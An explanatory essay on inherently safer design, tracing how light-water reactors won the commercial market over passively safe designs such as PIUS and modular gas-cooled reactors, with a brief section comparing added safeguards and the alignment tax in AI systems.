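# Why Inherently Safer Designs Lose Commercially, and What That Implies for Safer AI Architectures

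## What makes a design inherently safer, and what can it cost?

An inherently safer design is one in which the materials, physics or structure of a machine remove a hazard or keep it small. The more common approach leaves the hazard in place and adds safeguards, which are separate systems that detect or contain trouble. Chemical engineers gave this distinction its standard form, but it had a large commercial test in nuclear power. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, engineers designed and partly tested reactors that would stay cool after an accident without pumps or operators. Utilities bought almost none of them and stayed with light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow its neutrons, and depend far more on added safeguards. Some AI researchers now propose systems that would give up capability in return for safety, and the history of these reactors is some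 evidence of how buyers respond to that trade.

### Fission and decay heat

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, usually of uranium. A neutron strikes a nucleus, which breaks in two and releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The two fragments, called fission products, fly apart at high speed and carry most of the energy (Touran, 2011). The surrounding fuel stops them and heats up, and a coolant removes the heat. To shut the reactor down, operators or automatic systems insert control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

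A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because its fission products are radioactive, and no operator can switch off their decay. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, the reactor still produces roughly 7% of its earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% an hour later and about 1% after a day. The heat then declines much more slowly and remains significant for weeks. A large plant runs at around 3,000 megawatts of heat, so a day after shutdown it still produces about 30 megawatts.

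If nothing carries this heat away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel eventually melts. Before the fuel melts, its hot metal casing reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can explode.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 followed this course, and the National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives the timing. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically, emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling proceeded normally. The tsunami began arriving 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. Unit 1 had lost all electric power within the hour, and its core was damaged somewhere between the fourth and the seventh hour. Unit 3 kept a working battery and lasted until about hour 36. Decay heat was enough to damage both cores,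 even though the chain reaction had ended at the first shock.

### Inherent safety, passive safety and added safeguards

To illustrate the distinction, *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), contrasts building a riverside village on high ground with managing the flood risk by dikes and walls. On high ground, the hazard is gone regardless of what people do. An earth dike gives passive protection, which requires no power or attendant, but it can breach. Pumps and a night watchman protect the village only while the fuel lasts, the pumps work and the watchman does his job.

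Decay heat can melt a reactor's fuel. Most operating plants remove this heat with pumps, which need electricity from the grid or diesel generators. A passively safe plant cools the core with water that flows down by gravity from a tank above it, or that circulates around a loop because hot water rises and cool water sinks. A designer can also make the core small enough, and its power density low enough, that heat escapes through the vessel wall before the fuel gets hot enough to fail, so no equipment has to start up in an emergency.

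The nuclear industry used these words loosely until the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to define them. IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) reserves "inherent" for safety that comes from eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. Such a feature cannot fail, because the hazard no longer exists. All other protection is engineered and can fail, even if failure is very unlikely. Engineered systems are passive if they need no outside power, signals or forces, and active if they do.

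On this strict reading, even the small core with low power density is only passive, though of the highest grade, because it still produces decay heat and the design only ensures that the heat can escape. The comparative term "inherently safer" is broader and covers hazards that physics limits as well as hazards that the design eliminates.

The IAEA ranks protective features by how passive they are. The most passive, such as the casing of the fuel, involve no moving parts or fluids. The next category is systems in which only a fluid moves, followed by systems with moving parts such as check valves. The least passive systems need a battery-powered signal to open a valve and then work by gravity. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a device close to this last kind, an isolation condenser, which turns reactor steam back into water and returns it to the core by gravity. But its valves depended on electric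 power, and the National Research Council timeline lists the condenser as failed once that power was lost. The IAEA consultants had warned twenty years earlier that passive systems are not necessarily reliable.

The consultants were stricter still about the phrase "inherently safe". A reactor contains several hazards: radioactive fission products and their decay heat, the potential for a runaway chain reaction, and the energy stored in high temperatures, high pressures and reactive chemicals. A plant would have to eliminate all of them to be inherently safe, which the consultants thought impossible at any practical size. The phrase therefore makes sense only when it names a specific hazard. A plant without combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, but not necessarily against other hazards. Similarly, a coolant can avoid one hazard and still present another. Water cannot burn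 but has to be kept under high pressure to stay liquid at a reactor's working temperature, while liquid sodium needs no such pressure but burns in air.

The IAEA's newer guidance repeats the advice and also discourages related labels such as "catastrophe free", partly because readers could take the label on one design as confirmation that other designs are not safe enough. A vendor that sells both a conventional reactor and a safer one would have the same problem in its advertising.

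### Kletz's principle

Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI first articulated the general idea in 1978, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design* recounts that his starting point was the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 workers. Kletz called his lecture "What You Don't Have Can't Leak", meaning that engineers should ask whether a plant needs a dangerous substance, or so much of it, before they add systems to manage it.

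Kletz described four strategies under rather technical names: intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, later recast them in plainer words, which Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* sets beside the originals:

- Minimise, that is, keep less of the hazardous substance. The gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people in 1984. The substance that escaped was an intermediate, made on the way to the final product. As Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out, storing it was convenient but not essential. Had the plant used it up as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, against a hundred tons from a tank.
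- Substitute a less hazardous material or process. Manufacturers can make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics, from acetylene and hydrogen cyanide, or from propylene, ammonia and oxygen. The American engineers' society NSPE rates the explosion and poisoning hazards of the second route as much lower.
- Moderate the conditions, for instance by dilution, cooling or lower pressure. Alfred Nobel did something similar in 1867, when he soaked nitroglycerine into an inert carrier and so invented dynamite.
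- Simplify, so that there are fewer parts to fail and fewer ways for people to make mistakes.

These strategies can work against each other. Using less material may require a higher temperature or pressure, a trade-off that Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* treats as a normal part of the method. Sometimes the product itself is hazardous. Petrol has to be flammable, and AIChE concedes that a refinery designer can only reduce the amounts on site and improve the equipment around them.

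A reactor is closer to the petrol case than to Bhopal. The Bhopal plant stored its intermediate for convenience, whereas a reactor produces fission products in proportion to the energy the utility sells. A designer who wants less decay heat from a core has to accept less power from it.

### What a safer design can cost its buyer

Safety does not always cost extra. The book by Kletz that the IAEA consultants drew on is titled *Cheaper, Safer Plants*, and some nuclear engineers hoped that safer reactors would be cheaper too. Forsberg (1989) argued in *Developmental Light-Water Reactor Program*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, that safety and licensing already dominated the cost of existing reactors, so a radically different approach to safety should improve both safety and cost. But the same report and other documents of the period show several ways the buyer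 could end up paying extra for safety.

The most visible drawback is lower output per unit. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992) collected vendors' figures for ten designs. The three large conventional designs would each produce 1,300 or 1,350 megawatts of electricity, while two light-water designs with passive safety would each produce about 600. A helium-cooled design would produce 134 megawatts per reactor, so a plant would need four reactors to produce 536.

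Geometry explains part of the gap: a core produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a large core that has to cool itself gets too hot. Some of the water-cooled designs in Forsberg's programme met another ceiling, at around 700 megawatts, because power becomes unstable in bigger cores. Ordinary reactors suppress the instability with control rods. Forsberg's programme did not allow rods as a safety system, since moving parts can fail and saboteurs can misuse them, and the limit on size came with that choice. (Forsberg had filed patent reports on passive devices that might lift it.)

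The smaller size can raise the cost per megawatt, because the site, licence, staff and guards cost nearly as much for a small unit as for a large one. Some of the safety features are also expensive. The most ambitious water-cooled designs sat inside large vessels of prestressed concrete, which Forsberg counted as a significant part of the total capital cost. Smaller plants are faster to build, but they add less capacity per month of construction. In requirements issued in 1990, American utilities allowed 54 months to build a 1,300-megawatt plant and 42 months to build a 600-megawatt one, which works out to about 24 megawatts per month for the large plant and 14 for the small one.

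Untried parts are another source of cost. The IAEA notes that a design which departs from established practice needs substantial research and possibly a prototype, and that the first unit can cost significantly more than later ones. The buyer of that first unit carries the risk. The American utilities wrote "no prototype required" into their 1990 requirements for both large and passive designs. Forsberg listed the programme's own concepts and the helium-cooled reactor among the designs that might need a prototype. A buyer following the utilities' rule could therefore exclude the safest designs without comparing their safety.

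Flexibility is a less obvious loss, because operators can adjust a pump and a valve but not the flow from a tank that empties by gravity. The IAEA consultants acknowledged that active systems with variable controls are much more precise, which may be particularly desirable while operators are managing an accident. Daily operation would suffer less, since the vendors of all ten designs in the 1992 comparison promised output adjustable between 50 and 100% of full power.

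Nearly all these numbers are forecasts by vendors and designers for plants that nobody had yet built, so they warrant caution. But buyers at the time had little other information.

### The same distinction in AI

Large language models usually come with added safeguards. A developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor its behaviour, and hand control to a person when something looks wrong. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend such measures from other branches of engineering, including several different filters in a row, and class layered defences like these as structural. By Kletz's standard the filters are still added safeguards, because the model can still produce whatever they are meant to catch.

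The alternative is to change the model so that the hazard is absent or small. A developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, or build a non-agentic AI, one that predicts or explains but does not pursue goals in the world. Here too, a claim of safety has to name the hazard, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens may still write a persuasive fraudulent letter. Training also gives weaker assurance than chemistry. An inspector can establish that a building contains nothing combustible. Training a model not to deceive changes its tendencies, and the developer has to test how far the change goes, so the IAEA consultants would not have called this inherent safety.

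LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines an alignment tax, or safety tax, as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its makers intend, relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. The cost may include money, developers' time, additional computing power or lost performance. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If aligning the system eliminated all of its performance, the choice would be between an unaligned system and no system. *Alignment Tax* says the actual tax is probably between these extremes.

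Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) had already estimated part of this tax, the extra time needed to build an advanced AI carefully. He put it at a minimum of 50% more time than a project that took every shortcut would need, or two years more, whichever is less. His argument, now on the Alignment Forum, rests largely on comparisons with space probes, hospital equipment and nuclear plants built to avoid meltdowns, which he supposed would be harder to build than coal plants even without regulation. The 50% figure is a judgement based on these analogies, not on measurements of any AI project.

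According to Christiano, companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can lower it until developers would choose the aligned version anyway.

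## How did the light-water reactor win the market before its safety was settled?

American utilities bought light-water reactors in large numbers between 1963 and 1975, before any vendor had a passively safe reactor ready to sell. Every commercial plant they ordered in the twentieth century and later completed dates from those twelve years. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) gives the best-known explanation. It argues that the US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines, and that by the time other designs were ready, light water was too far ahead to catch. It also suggests that the market had settled on an inferior technology. There is good evidence for the head start, but much weaker evidence that light water was inferior.

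### Submarines and Shippingport

Diesel engines need air, which limited how long submarines could stay under water. After the Second World War, the US Navy tried to extend that time by working on nuclear power, snorkels, and engines that reused their own exhaust mixed with stored oxygen. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the nuclear project, chose a pressurised-water reactor before studies of other reactor types were complete. In this kind of light-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core liquid, and its heat boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The other commercial kind, the boiling-water reactor, makes steam in the core.

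The navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in another early submarine, the *Seawolf*. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, this reactor had superior characteristics but was less reliable, and the navy made pressurised water its standard. By the end of 1960, the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the navy's main reactor contractors, had by then finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

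The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, grew out of a project to build an aircraft carrier reactor. Rickover preferred the carrier project but proposed the power station as a fallback because it would still yield useful information for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Utilities were in no hurry either, since coal and hydroelectric dams served them well. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, they joined in partly because they feared that the federal government would otherwise set up its own nuclear power company. Duquesne Light of Pittsburgh was the first utility to join.

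The AEC also tested other designs. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, lists thirteen plants from the demonstration programme that the AEC opened in 1955. Eight used light water, and the other five were each of a different type: a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite core, a fast breeder, an organic-cooled reactor, a heavy-water reactor and a helium-cooled one. (Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water.) The breeder, Fermi 1, never entered commercial operation because of persistent technical and safety problems. The helium-cooled plant, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, did not start until 1967, when the rush to buy light-water reactors was already well under way.

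### Fixed prices and the rush of orders

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that by 1962 light water was the most promising reactor type in the short term, while breeders and gas-cooled reactors were still in development. But small light-water plants could not compete with coal, utilities would not risk larger ones, and orders stopped. A congressional committee then earmarked $20 million to help build light-water plants of commercial size. Westinghouse built two, which cost their owners about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

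In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. The contract was of a kind known as turnkey: the manufacturer designed and built the whole plant for a fixed price and absorbed any overrun. Oyster Creek promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Cowan puts at 60% below the AEC's estimate of the year before. Other manufacturers made similar offers, and utilities had signed thirteen turnkey contracts when General Electric withdrew its offer in June 1966. (Some counts include a fourteenth, with a capped price.)

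General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on their turnkey plants, but utilities saw only the low prices. They ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of them without a fixed price. The turnkey prices also distorted the public record, because utilities reported what they paid, not what the manufacturers spent. Montgomery and Quirk consider cost comparisons that use the figures for 1968 to 1971 almost worthless.

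Utilities had just as little operating experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. By the time the first full-scale plants started operating, utilities had ordered another 70,000 megawatts. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, competition could hardly sort good designs from bad when buyers knew so little about cost or performance.

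The same haste affected safety. Utilities were buying 926-megawatt units before anyone had run one that large, and a unit of that size has to get rid of more than four times as much decay heat as a 200-megawatt one. General Electric and Westinghouse both told Congress in the mid-1950s that they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a plant's owner would have to pay for an accident. Congress did not separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion until 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the new commission required design changes, even to plants under construction. By then utilities had placed all the twentieth-century orders that would lead to finished plants.

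### How France came to buy American designs

In the first years of civil nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked more likely to dominate than light-water reactors. Britain and France built reactors that were cooled by carbon dioxide and used graphite to slow the neutrons. Operators could refuel them without shutting down, which suited the production of plutonium for weapons. The passively safe designs of the 1980s also used gas and graphite, but they were different reactors, cooled by helium.

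When six European countries founded the nuclear organisation Euratom in 1957, France had the only European reactor design on offer and hoped Euratom would spread it across the continent. But under its agreement with Euratom, the United States subsidised only reactor types tested in America. Cowan compares these subsidies to the turnkey contracts, since both covered part of early buyers' costs and both benefited General Electric and Westinghouse.

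The rush of American orders then persuaded Europeans that light-water reactors had made a breakthrough, and the Europeans' readiness to drop their own designs reassured American utilities in turn. France sold its last gas-graphite plant in 1967, to Spain, as Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* recounts, and adopted light-water reactors for its own programme two years later.

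### Increasing returns

Cowan drew on a model from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies compete, and each improves with experience as more people adopt it, which makes it more valuable to the next buyer. Buyers have to replace worn-out equipment, so they take the version available at the time and gain nothing from later improvements. No one owns either technology, so no one can cut its price to attract early buyers.

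To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose design A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 1 for every earlier sale of A, and design B is worth 8, plus 2 for every earlier sale of B. The first buyer compares 10 with 8 and takes A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also takes A, as does every later buyer. Yet if they all took B, their total payoff would be higher once there were six or more of them. Twenty buyers would get a total of 540 from B, compared with 390 from A.

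Arthur argues that small policy incentives stop working once one technology is well ahead. A subsidy of 2 to the first buyer would make B equal to A at the start. The second buyer would then find the two equal without a subsidy, and the third would prefer B. After ten sales of A, however, A's payoff is 20 and B's is still 8, so the first buyer of B needs a subsidy of 12. That sale raises B's payoff to 10, so the next buyer needs 10, and the four after that need 8, 6, 4 and 2, for a total of 42. After twenty sales of A, the total would be 132.

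In this example A wins every time. In Arthur's main model, buyers arrive in random order, and one group initially prefers A while the other prefers B. As long as sales are fairly even, everyone buys what they prefer. But chance may put A far enough ahead that its improvements outweigh the second group's preference for B. If that group initially values B at 3 more than A, and each sale adds 1 to a technology's payoff, its members switch once A leads by more than 3 sales, and from then on nobody buys B. Chance could equally have put B ahead, so the winner need not be the better technology.

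### Learning which technology is better

Cowan added a second mechanism, which is that buyers are uncertain how good a new technology is, and only trials reduce that uncertainty. He compared the problem to a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. A player who loses once or twice on a good arm may never try it again, and so never find out that it was good. Meanwhile the player keeps learning about an arm that pays tolerably well.

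A utility that tries an unusual reactor design bears the loss if it fails, while every other utility learns from the result without sharing that loss. Utilities acting separately will therefore experiment too little. A government can take the value of the information into account, and the AEC tried to do so with its demonstration programme. But one plant of each alternative type was a small sample. Fermi 1 may have failed because breeders are difficult or because that plant had particular faults, and American utilities did not pay for a second breeder to find out.

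### Did light water improve with experience?

Cowan's evidence for the first mechanism includes an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing one nuclear plant cut the cost of later plants by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. These gains from experience shrink quickly. If the third and fourth plants brought still smaller savings, a rival could have matched most of this learning after building a few plants. In the illustration above, by contrast, A's advantage grows by the same amount with every sale.

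The reported capital costs of reactors rose from about $150 per kilowatt in the late 1960s to $560 in 1976, while general prices rose by only 67%. The early figures are too low, for the reason Montgomery and Quirk give, but costs kept rising after the turnkey plants were finished. Gillespie and colleagues write that plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as those completed earlier. They list several likely causes, including stricter safety rules, larger and more complex designs, and inexperienced owners, since about half the utilities that bought reactors bought only one.

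Rising costs do not refute Cowan, because lock-in depends on how light water compared with its rivals, and stricter rules would probably have made the rivals more expensive too. Utilities kept ordering light-water reactors while costs rose, which suggests that familiarity and confidence mattered more than any fall in cost. Cowan's mechanism of learning about payoffs fits that pattern better than Arthur's model does.

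### Was light water inferior?

Cowan compared reactors by load factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces. In averages up to 1987, heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones, though he acknowledged that the figures did not adjust for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better if each country counts as one observation, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but still not as good as heavy water. His figures for the cost of electricity from the Candu, Canada's heavy-water reactor, came partly from publications by Ontario Hydro, the utility that operated it. These comparisons of load factor and cost do not establish that a rival to light water was safer.

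Early cost estimates did not clearly favour the alternatives. Cowan cites a 1954 review by Theodore Stern, which estimated that a boiling-water reactor would produce the cheapest electricity, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder came next at 0.65 cents, then pressurised water at 0.68, with a sodium-graphite reactor last at 1.03. Stern thought even the gap between first and last might be within the margin of error.

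The results from the AEC's test reactors are stronger evidence for light water. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that it was more economical and reliable than its rivals in both the experimental and the demonstration plants, and that this was the main reason the others failed in the United States. The comparison was uneven, because light water had more plants and years of naval work behind it, while the helium-cooled reactor had barely been tested. Still, a utility in 1965 had good reason to think that light water carried less commercial risk.

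Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. This definition also makes his claim that light water was inferior impossible to document, because nobody can observe how a rival reactor would have performed after decades of investment it never received. In his summary, Cowan writes only that light water "is considered inferior".

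Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, with mostly discouraging results. In 1957 one of the air-cooled graphite piles that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire and burned for three days. The first commercial stations, called Magnox after the alloy around their fuel, could not run hotter than 360°C, which Science in Parliament's *Britain's Nuclear Power Industry and the Prospect of its Revival* (2024) describes as too low for efficient steam generation. Their successor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, was meant to fix this. The state electricity company ordered the first such station, Dungeness B, in 1965 to show that Britain had a world-beating design. It did not start up until December 1982, at more than five times the estimated cost and with its intended output cut by over 20%.

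In 1972 the company's chairman, Arthur Hawkins, was already calling the choice of this reactor an economic catastrophe. Britain turned to an American pressurised-water design in the 1980s, at least as much because of its own reactors' failures as because of light water's lead. But *Why British nuclear flopped* argues that better managers later got the advanced gas-cooled reactors to run efficiently, and Cowan noted that they had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. Dungeness B may therefore be better evidence about how Britain built reactors than about gas cooling.

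### The economists' objection

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get locked into inferior technology. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but sometimes the chosen technology is as good as any other, and sometimes people regret a choice they could not have known was wrong at the time. In their view, a market has failed only if people passed up a better option that was known and achievable. They found no convincing case of such a failure.

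Judging by Stern's figures, if choosing light water was a mistake, buyers could not have recognised it. Anyone who argues that the mistake was avoidable would have to show that the government should have paid for more trials before the orders came in. Cowan's second mechanism supports that argument, because private buyers had too little reason to pay for trials themselves.

Liebowitz and Margolis also object to Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the competing technologies. An owner who expects large later profits can pay the first buyers to adopt. In the illustration, the owner of B would have to pay the first buyer only slightly more than 2. Liebowitz and Margolis cite video recorders as an example. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of launching there because VHS tapes could record for longer.

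The turnkey contracts were payments of this kind, and they worked. Light water's rivals could in principle have done the same, and Montgomery and Quirk include General Atomics, maker of the helium-cooled reactor, among the smaller manufacturers that offered fixed prices. But a reactor costs far more than a video recorder, and even General Electric and Westinghouse gave up fixed prices after about three years of losses. A smaller company with a less proven design would have faced a greater risk of losses and had less money to cover them.

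Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that buyers' rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in more likely. A utility that expected everyone else to buy light-water reactors had a reason to buy them too, because it could expect more suppliers, trained staff and shared experience.

It is also questionable whether light water's success was a market outcome. The navy chose the design, the AEC paid for much of the research, and Congress capped liability. AIER (2026), an American research institute that favours free markets, adds that state regulation let utilities recover their investment from customers, which acted as insurance for companies trying an experimental technology. The case is therefore poor evidence of what private buyers would have done alone, and if light water was a mistake, the government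 shares the responsibility.

### If light water was the better choice

Utilities committed to 70,000 megawatts of light-water reactors before they had results from a full-scale plant, so they had no way to check whether light water was the best reactor available in the 1960s. If it was, they chose correctly, and the safer designs that came later lost to a good competitor with a lot of operating experience.

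A reactor can also be the best choice for its owner but not for the people who live near it. The Price-Anderson Act capped what an owner would pay after an accident, whatever type of reactor it ran. Owners still had reason to protect their own plants, but a safer design saved them no money on damage above the cap. By the lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues report, the cap was worth about $14 billion to the industry up to 2005, slightly more than the AEC's known spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972. Other estimates are several times higher.

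Finally, a late challenger can be better and still not be worth switching to. In the illustration, choosing B from the start gives the higher total payoff if there will be more than five buyers. Once buyers have taten ten units of A, switching to B raises the total only if more than 25 buyers are still to come. Hardly any remained in the United States, where utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled sixteen in 1975 and 1976.

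## How did the inherently safe reactors work, and were they really safer?

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with an equipment fault, and the operators then made it much worse. According to *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak et al., 1984), the plant lost the normal water supply to its steam generators, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction as intended. A relief valve opened to release excess pressure but failed to close. Emergency pumps started adding water to the reactor, also as intended. But the operators took a high water level in one part of the system as a sign that the reactor was too full, so they throttled the pumps and then shut them off. They did not notice the open valve for 140 minutes, while the core lost water and overheated.

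Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his co-authors did not think existing reactors were dangerous. They estimated that improvements since the accident had already cut the chance of a core melt by a factor of three to six. But the improvements also made plants more complex and expensive, and nobody could be sure of the probabilities. A 1975 study had estimated one core melt in about 15,000 years of operation for a pressurised-water reactor, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Independent reviewers thought even that range was too narrow.

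Weinberg and his co-authors therefore called for a reactor whose safety followed from simple physical features that the public could understand. They proposed a prototype of about 100 megawatts, costing about $500 million. Their first choice was a Swedish design called PIUS, and the other serious candidate was a small gas-cooled reactor. They gave sodium-cooled reactors less attention because these use plutonium fuel. Two years later, however, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho passed a demanding test at full power. All three designs rely on what the IAEA calls passive safety to deal with decay heat.

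### PIUS and its pool of borated water

The Swedish manufacturer ASEA-ATOM began work on PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety) in 1979. *Inherently Safe Reactors Designs* (Ragheb, 2004) reduces the aim of PIUS to two conditions: water must always cover the core, and the core must never produce more heat than that water can carry away. The designers wanted the plant to meet both conditions without relying on any pump, valve or operator, even during an attack.

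The pressurised-water core sits at the bottom of a concrete vessel with a cavity 13 metres wide and about 35 metres high, surrounded by a pool of cold water. The pool contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops a chain reaction. The core heats a separate stream of water that contains little boron. This water rises through a tall column and passes through a steam generator, then a pump returns it to the core. It leaves the core at about 270°C, while the pool stays at about 50°C, but both are at a pressure of roughly 90 atmospheres.

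The hot circuit connects to the pool through two openings with no solid barrier, one below the core and one at the top of the column. The National Research Council's 1992 assessment calls these openings density locks. In each lock, hot water lies on top of cold. The layers stay apart because hot water is less dense, and a honeycomb about 1.5 metres deep keeps currents from mixing them.

The locks hold the pool back only while the pump is running. Hot water in the column weighs less than the same height of pool water, which creates a difference in pressure at the bottom:

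pressure difference = (density of cold water − density of hot water) × gravity × height

For a column of about 30 metres, this is around half an atmosphere, and it pushes pool water towards the core. In normal operation the control system adjusts the pump until the pressure needed to drive water up through the core and column matches this push. The boundary between hot and cold water then stays still.

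If the pump loses power or seizes, the balance disappears and pool water flows in through the lower lock. Its boron stops the chain reaction. The water then picks up decay heat, rises through the column, leaves through the upper lock and sinks again in the pool. If the pool's cooling has also failed, the water eventually boils, but there is enough to keep the core covered for a week. After that, a fire engine could refill the vessel.

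Saboteurs would have to remove a huge shield plug to reach the core, and the plant would keep the tools for this at another site. Reassembling the tools would take at least two days. According to Weinberg and colleagues, several dozen experts looked for a credible sequence of failures or attacks that would seriously damage the core, and found none.

The experts had more doubts about everyday operation. A surprising number of factors affected the position of the boundary between hot and cold water, and Weinberg and his co-authors considered the computer model of that boundary uncertain. Experiments were under way in Sweden and Tennessee. A disturbance too large for the honeycomb to absorb would let boron into the core and shut the plant down, which is safe but costs the owner money. Maintenance crews would also have to reach some of the equipment through deep water.

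By 1992 the PIUS design had grown to 640 megawatts of electricity, and its steam generators had moved outside the vessel. The National Research Council still regarded it as a preliminary design with no relevant operating experience. No one has built a PIUS plant, so the evidence for its safety comes from analysis and small experiments.

### The modular gas-cooled reactor

The modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor combines heat-resistant fuel with a core that produces little heat for its size. Each fuel particle is a uranium kernel less than a millimetre across, coated with porous carbon, dense carbon, silicon carbide and a second layer of dense carbon, which together hold in the fission products. In *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, the German nuclear safety organisation GRS describes graphite balls 6 centimetres wide that each contain 10,000 to 20,000 of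 these particles. German and Chinese designs pile such balls into a vessel, while the American design puts the particles into stacked graphite blocks. In both, graphite slows the neutrons and helium carries away the heat.

The coated particles retain most fission products up to about 1,600°C, while the metal casing of light-water fuel begins to fail at about 800°C. Lyman (2021) gives these figures in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, a critical review of reactor designs for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

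The modular core also has much less heat to lose per litre. Weinberg and colleagues give its power density as 3 kilowatts per litre, compared with 100 for a pressurised-water reactor. An hour after shutdown, decay heat is about 2% of full power, which is 60 watts per litre in the modular core and 2,000 in the pressurised-water core.

When the helium stops flowing, the core heats up, and its uranium starts to absorb more neutrons without splitting. This stops the chain reaction even if no one inserts a control rod. Decay heat then spreads through the graphite to the vessel wall and radiates to a cooling system outside, where air circulates without fans. In the American design, heat can also escape into the surrounding earth if this system fails. The fuel heats up slowly because the graphite can store a lot of heat. According to Lyman, the fuel could take tens of hours to reach 1,600°C, whereas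 light-water fuel can reach its failure temperature within minutes in the worst case.

The method works only if the core is small. The Xe-100, a recent American design, produces 200 megawatts of heat, and Lyman cites an analysis in which its fuel exceeds 1,700°C after all the helium leaks out. Keeping the fuel below 1,600°C would mean cutting the output by about a sixth, to 165 megawatts.

### The loss-of-cooling tests at HTR-PM

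China has built two gas-cooled reactor modules, together called HTR-PM, on the coast of Shandong province. In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested each in turn. The module was running at 200 megawatts of heat when they switched off its power supply. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped, and the engineers closed off the steam generators so that no heat could escape that way. The shutdown rods dropped into the core. By the usual figures for decay heat, the module was then producing about 14 megawatts, falling to 4 after an hour and 2 after a day.

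Both modules cooled without any powered system. IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor* reports that the temperature stabilised within 35 hours. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that the helium leaves the core at 750°C in normal operation, and that the Chinese researchers give 1,620°C as the proven limit for the fuel. Earlier tests of this kind used reactors no larger than 45 megawatts, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*. Since larger cores are harder to cool, the result is the best evidence so far that passive cooling works in a commercial plant.

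The test was still less severe than the worst accident. Each module was running at 80% of its 250-megawatt capacity. The engineers also kept the helium under controlled pressure, whereas a broken pipe would let it escape. GRS considers simple calculations enough to show that the reactor would survive this too. Some experimental support comes from the AVR, a small German reactor where operators in the late 1980s simulated a rapid loss of helium with no emergency cooling.

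The shutdown rods went in during the Chinese test, so it is also weak evidence on whether the chain reaction would have stopped without them. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency tested this on 27 March 2024 in its 30-megawatt HTTR reactor. It stopped all the helium circulators at full power and did not insert the control rods. The core briefly got hotter, and then power fell to about zero. Two years earlier, the agency had switched off both the circulators and the cooling around the vessel, but at only 9 megawatts.

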